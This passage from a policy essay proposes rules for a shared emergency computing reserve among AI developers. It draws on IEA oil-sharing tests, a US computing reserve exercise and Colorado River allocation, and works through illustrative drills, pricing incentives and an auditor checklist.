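A pool run by the largest companies could give them another advantage over everyone else. GAO raised a similar concern that oil companies outside the IEA agreement would have no legal defence for making the same deals. Under American law, interested companies and members of the public may attend many of the meetings, though not those of the IEA's own bodies, and anyone with an interest can ask the attorney general to change or revoke a plan. The Justice Department and the FTC must also report on the effects on small business.

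An AI pool could publish its admission requirements and let the administrator, not the existing members, decide who meets them. A developer that only borrows computing power shouldn't have to meet the security standard for hosting a rival's model. Fees based on need would also keep the cost of joining down. If a developer with a need of 5 joined A, B and C, it would pay $1.25 million a year, a quarter of what its own reserve would cost (again illustrative). Members should remain free to lend or sell to companies outside the pool.

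Small developers may rent their chips from a member. If C freed its reserve by interrupting them first, the pool would protect its members by harming their smallest competitors. The agreement should require C to interrupt its own optional work before it interrupts a competing developer, unless that developer has accepted interruption in return for a lower price.

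## Testing the rules and revising them

C can promise to interrupt its own optional work before a small competitor's work, but until its engineers try, nobody knows whether they can tell the two kinds of work apart in time. IEA members had the same doubts about their own rules, and they tested the oil-sharing system seven times between 1976 and 1992.

### The IEA's allocation tests

In each test, governments, companies and IEA staff worked through a shortage on paper, exchanging figures, offers and requests without moving any oil. The IEA history and a later review, GAO (1993), describe the first four tests.

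| Year | What the test simulated | Who took part | What failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Data reporting, calculation of supply rights, rescheduling of cargoes | IEA staff, governments and oil companies, but not the national emergency organisations | Companies feared that competitors would not share the burden |
| 1978 | The whole system for the first time | Governments, companies and IEA staff | Prices |
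| 1980 | Procedures, communications and data processing | The same groups, with more attention to the national organisations | Prices; oil also disappeared from the figures |
| 1983 | A 16 per cent loss of supply | All 21 members, oil companies, large industrial users and ten American states | Prices; many offers of oil were also unrealistic |

In the IEA's 1980 test of its emergency oil-sharing system, some oil was recorded as leaving one country but never as arriving in another. IEA staff had to resolve large discrepancies by estimate, even though the test used old figures that countries had had time to correct. The IEA called the system workable, but GAO reported that staff at the US Department of Energy had "serious reservations" about whether it would work in an emergency. The oil industry's advisory board pointed out that the test had succeeded only because companies volunteered oil,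 and that their willingness to do so in a real emergency would depend on the terms.

The IEA then increased the number of companies reporting to it from 33 to 48 and clarified its instructions. The discrepancies in the 1983 test still came to about 1 per cent of the group's supply, and as much as 5 per cent for some members. Most of the large discrepancies were in the figures for the United States, Norway, Britain and Canada, all big oil traders. According to GAO, the Department of Energy left US companies to resolve the American discrepancies but never told them there were any.

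Heavy traders have more transactions to record, so there are more chances for their records to differ from their partners'. For example, ships change destination at sea, and one country may count a cargo weeks before the other does. In an AI pool, C would probably have the most loans to account for, so errors in its records would affect the others most.

### How the United States reduced its obligation

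The 1983 test took 17 months to prepare and eight weeks to run. The organisers imagined a partial blockage of the Strait of Hormuz and sabotage at Nigerian ports. Twelve countries had to supply oil to the other nine, and the United States had to supply the most.

Two weeks into the test, American officials assumed that foreign suppliers would cancel most of their deliveries to the US government's oil reserve. This lowered American imports on paper and cut the country's obligation by 54 per cent, from 6.8 million tonnes to 3.1 million, according to GAO's *Assessment Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Fourth Test* (1983). More than two-thirds of the cancelled oil came from Britain, where the simulated disruption had not affected production. The British government refused to change its export figures to match.

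American companies offered 8.1 million tonnes, far more than they owed. One company offered more than the entire American obligation, and more than it had imported into the country in all of 1981. It had not reduced its stocks and supplies to fit the scenario, as it was meant to. Offers also cost nothing, because the test had no prices. Governments and companies had argued about prices throughout the preparations. The United States, West Germany and several oil companies said that they would learn nothing from invented prices, which might also set a false standard for a real emergency. Supporters of including prices asked why companies would behave less realistically over prices than over anything else.

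The IEA criticised the American approach. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1987) recounts that the United States persuaded the other members to make the next test, in 1985, much narrower, limiting it to training and leaving out price negotiations, compulsory supply orders and the sharing of burdens among companies. American officials required their companies to "volunteer" so much oil that the IEA had to give back a substantial part of it. Nearly everyone judged the test a success, though large unexplained discrepancies remained.

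The IEA learned from its tests. It included some pricing elements in the 1988 test, and after the 1992 test it completely revised its operating manuals. But members who expect criticism have a reason to make the next test easier, so an auditor, not the members, should choose a pool's scenarios and record any assumption that lowers a member's obligation. Members should face no penalty for failures in drills meant to find faults in the rules, but they should face one for failing an unannounced check of their reserves, because otherwise a member could neglect its reserve without consequence.

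### The US computing reserve exercise

The proposed National Strategic Computing Reserve has had one tabletop session, held on 21 August 2024 with officials from across the federal government. In three exercises across two crisis scenarios, participants examined how the reserve would be organised, how it would operate in a crisis, and what might keep agencies from joining (Cohen and Patel, 2024, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*).

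The federal computing research programme (NITRD) commissioned the exercise from a policy institute run by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit. The 2020 coronavirus consortium had provided an outline for the reserve, but IDA notes that the reserve still needed formal policies and procedures. Cohen and Patel acknowledge in *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025) that deciding how to allocate and manage the resources "can be complex". NITRD lists one later activity, a workshop in March 2025.

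A discussion like this is cheap and can reveal gaps in the rules. To test whether chips will arrive on time, AI developers would also need to actually hand some over.

### The Colorado River

Even rules that pass a test go out of date. People who know them leave, and many participants in the IEA's 1983 test had missed the previous one. Manufacturers stop making the chips that an agreement names. The agreement's numbers become less accurate, as they have on the Colorado River.

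In the Colorado River Compact of 1922, seven American states divided the river by volume. The Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada) each got 7.5 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres). The states relied on an estimate that the river's flow had averaged about 18 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 1921, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*. Those years were unusually wet. A good year now brings perhaps 12 million, and the bureau expects about 11.4 million by 2035, according to Colorado Politics' *With guidelines expiring, the feds release a draft plan* (2026).

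The two basins' shares add up to 15 million acre-feet, so at least one basin must take less than its share if only 12 million are available (an illustrative figure that ignores Mexico's share and evaporation). If the Upper Basin must let 7.5 million flow downstream, it keeps 4.5 million and bears the whole shortage. If each basin instead has a right to half the river, both get 6 million.

The states have argued about this for years. In early August 2026, Arizona seemed likely to sue the Upper Basin states for letting too little water through, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026). The Upper Basin states say they already go without about 1.3 million acre-feet a year, and are not paid for it, while the Lower Basin drains the reservoirs.

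The current Colorado River shortage rules date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026. The states missed federal deadlines for a replacement in November 2025 and February 2026. On 31 July the federal government published its own plan, which could impose compulsory cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet on the Lower Basin but includes only voluntary savings of up to 200,000 acre-feet for the Upper Basin. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that the government adopted a ten-year framework and guidelines for 2027 and 2028 on 21 August. The states still had no agreement of their own, and unless they reach one, the government expects to issue new guidelines every two years until 2036. Colorado's lead negotiator, Becky Mitchell, said that constant renegotiation would be "incredibly difficult", according to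 Colorado Politics' *New federal plan sets short-term rules for Colorado River management* (2026).

If the organisations are promised fixed amounts that add up to more than the pool has, they still have to decide how to split the shortage. Percentage shares settle that in advance, but fixed amounts are easier to plan around. If A's repair needs at least 35 units at once, a percentage share that falls from 40 units to 32 is useless for it. The pool can combine the two by reserving a fixed amount for urgent work and dividing the rest by percentage.

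AI developers should also update the numbers by formula and renegotiate the rules only when something important changes. They have no federal government to step in if they fail to agree, so they need to name an arbitrator who can set temporary terms.

### When a company doubles in six months

Percentages go wrong too if they rest on old measurements. The IEA's baseline covers the latest four quarters for which it has figures, which leaves out the most recent quarter. Suppose A grows steadily from 100 units on 1 January to 200 on 1 July, while B and C stay at 300 and 600. (All figures for the three companies are illustrative.) On 1 July the baseline runs from April of the previous year to March. A had 100 units in the first three quarters and averaged 125 in the last, so

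A's baseline = (100 + 100 + 100 + 125) ÷ 4 ≈ 106

| Share of combined capacity on 1 July | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the annual baseline | 10.6% | 29.8% | 59.6% |
| Actual | 18.2% | 27.3% | 54.5% |

Organisation A keeps about 11 units in reserve when it should keep 20. This benefits A as long as only the others have emergencies. But if all three have emergencies at once and share 100 units according to past use, A gets 11 instead of 18.

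A shorter baseline reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The draft trigger for a compute shortage uses a 90-day average, which for A would be 175 units. If a fire destroys 36 of A's 200 units, A has lost more than 20 per cent of 175 and qualifies for help. But its remaining 164 units are more than 90 per cent of 175, so A counts as recovered under the draft. The help then ends after 72 hours with nothing repaired. The agreement should end the help when A has replaced most of the units it lost. For reserve obligations, the administrator could update each company's figure monthly from metered data.

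### Two drills

In these drills the companies again have 100, 300 and 600 units, with reserves of 10, 30 and 60. They use one rule at each step. Both emergencies begin at 9:00 on a Monday, and the pool charges 3 per unit-day.

| Step and rule | Only A hit | All three hit |
|---|---|---|
| First call | A fire shuts down 40 of A's units | Shared software has put the same dangerous fault in each company's public model |
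| Finding: administrator for lost chips, assessors for safety | Approved at 11:00 from meter readings | Approved at 11:00 by two of the three assessors |
| Claim: own reserve counts first | 40, less A's own 10, leaves 30 | 40, 50 and 60, against a pool of 100 |
| Allocation: by reserve if one is hit, the combined rule if all are | B lends 10 and C lends 20 | A gets 40, B 30 and C 30; from day four, 32, 31 and 37 |
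| Delivery: a third of each reserve in 4 hours, the rest in 48 | All 30 units by 15:00 | C sends A 20 units by 15:00 and 10 more on Wednesday |
| End: 72 hours after recovery | Day 12 | Day 12 |
| Price of the loan | A owes B 360 and C 720 | A owes C 804 and B owes C 27 |
| Customers' credits: borrower repays | B claims 60 and C claims 90 | C claims 120; A owes 116 and B owes 4 |
| Final bill | A pays 1,190 | A pays 920 and B pays 31 |

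In the first drill, A accepts only 50 of the 90 that C claims for its customers. Within 30 days, A pays 1,210, which covers the 50, half of the disputed 40 and everything else it owes. The arbitrator chooses A's figure, so C returns 20.

In the second drill, A borrows 20 units for two days, 30 for one day and 22 for nine days. The total is 268 unit-days, which costs 804 at the pool's price. A cannot get its full award of 40 units until Wednesday, because the slower part of C's reserve takes two days to arrive. By then, most of the three-day period of equal awards is over.

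### Where the rules conflict

The second drill almost fails at the finding. No one has lost any chips because of the faulty models, so the shortage trigger doesn't apply. The safety trigger does, but as drafted it provides only for responders. The companies need to add that a safety finding also allows a claim for computing power.

The first drill has a similar problem if the fire destroys A's own reserve. The pool would still deduct the reserve's 10 units from A's claim, so a rule meant to penalise neglect would leave A short even if it had been careful. The administrator could waive the deduction if A's reserve had passed a recent inspection and the emergency destroyed it.

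The price affects how much each company receives as well as what it pays. Suppose the market price rises to 9 while all three companies are in trouble. B can profit by borrowing more than it needs, so it doubles its claim from 50 to 100. For the first three days B gains nothing, because the equal awards rule still gives it 30 units. From day four the proportional rule applies, and if the assessors don't notice the exaggeration, everyone's share changes.

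| Units from day four | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 3, honest claims | 32 | 31 | 37 |
| Price 3, B doubles its claim | 28 | 42 | 30 |
| Price 9, A claims only what it needs to protect the public | 20 | 36 | 44 |

B gains 11 units, worth 594 to it over nine days. C would drop to 27 units, but its guarantee raises that to 30, and the extra three units come from both A and B.

Charging 9 per unit per day removes B's reason to exaggerate, but A can afford only the 20 units that keep its model from harming the public. It borrows 10 of them for 12 days and pays 1,080, more than the 804 it paid for a much larger loan at the lower price. B and C get the units that A gives up. The lower price is better for A, but it works only if the awards are equal or the claims are reliably checked.

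C has the strongest complaint about the second drill. It initially gets only half of its own computing reserve, and it gets no team of responders under the earlier triage figures, yet it pays most of the standing cost under the Shapley value. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they leave C worse off in a shared emergency than if it had never joined, so it might refuse to take part.

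The companies could let a member that gets no team keep its whole computing reserve. That would leave 40 units for A and B. A would get 25, including the 20 that protect the public, and B would get 15, its guaranteed half. B would have two teams of responders to make up for getting less computing power. Alternatively, A and B could pay part of C's standing fee the following year, which would leave more computing power for repairs during the emergency.

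### What an auditor should check

Most faults in a reserve are easy to find if somebody looks before an emergency. An auditor who works for no member should check for them at least once a year and test the reserves every three months.

| What to check | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Reserved chips | Request 10 units without warning, time the handover and run a standard job on them |
| Records of loans | Compare what each lender says it sent with what the borrower says it received |
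| Responders | Call them, and add up the days they have promised to others |
| Customer contracts | See whether the contracts that allow interruption cover the whole reserve |
| Evaluators' access | Ask an evaluator to start work at each company within four hours |
| Bills | Recalculate them from meter readings, and look for machines that a borrower rented out during a loan |
| Guarantees and legal approvals | Confirm that the bank will still pay and that no approval is about to expire |

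Comparing the loan records matters most after a large emergency, when errors like those in the oil tests could change what every member owes. The auditor should also follow up on faults from the previous drill, because the discrepancies the IEA found in 1983 were about as large as those in earlier tests.

Some changes are too important to wait for a yearly review. Any of these events should oblige the members to meet within 30 days, with the arbitrator setting temporary terms if they have not agreed within 90 (the thresholds are illustrative):

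- A member's share of combined computing capacity moves more than 5 percentage points from its baseline. A's share moved by almost 8 in the example.
- A company joins, leaves or merges with another member.
- The market price of computing power stays above twice the pool's price for a month.
- A new type of chip makes up half of any member's capacity.
- An emergency fits neither trigger, or a member misses a deadline in a drill or a real emergency.
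- Two members have emergencies at once, when the standing fees paid for a reserve that covers only one.
- A court or government changes what the members may lawfully do together.
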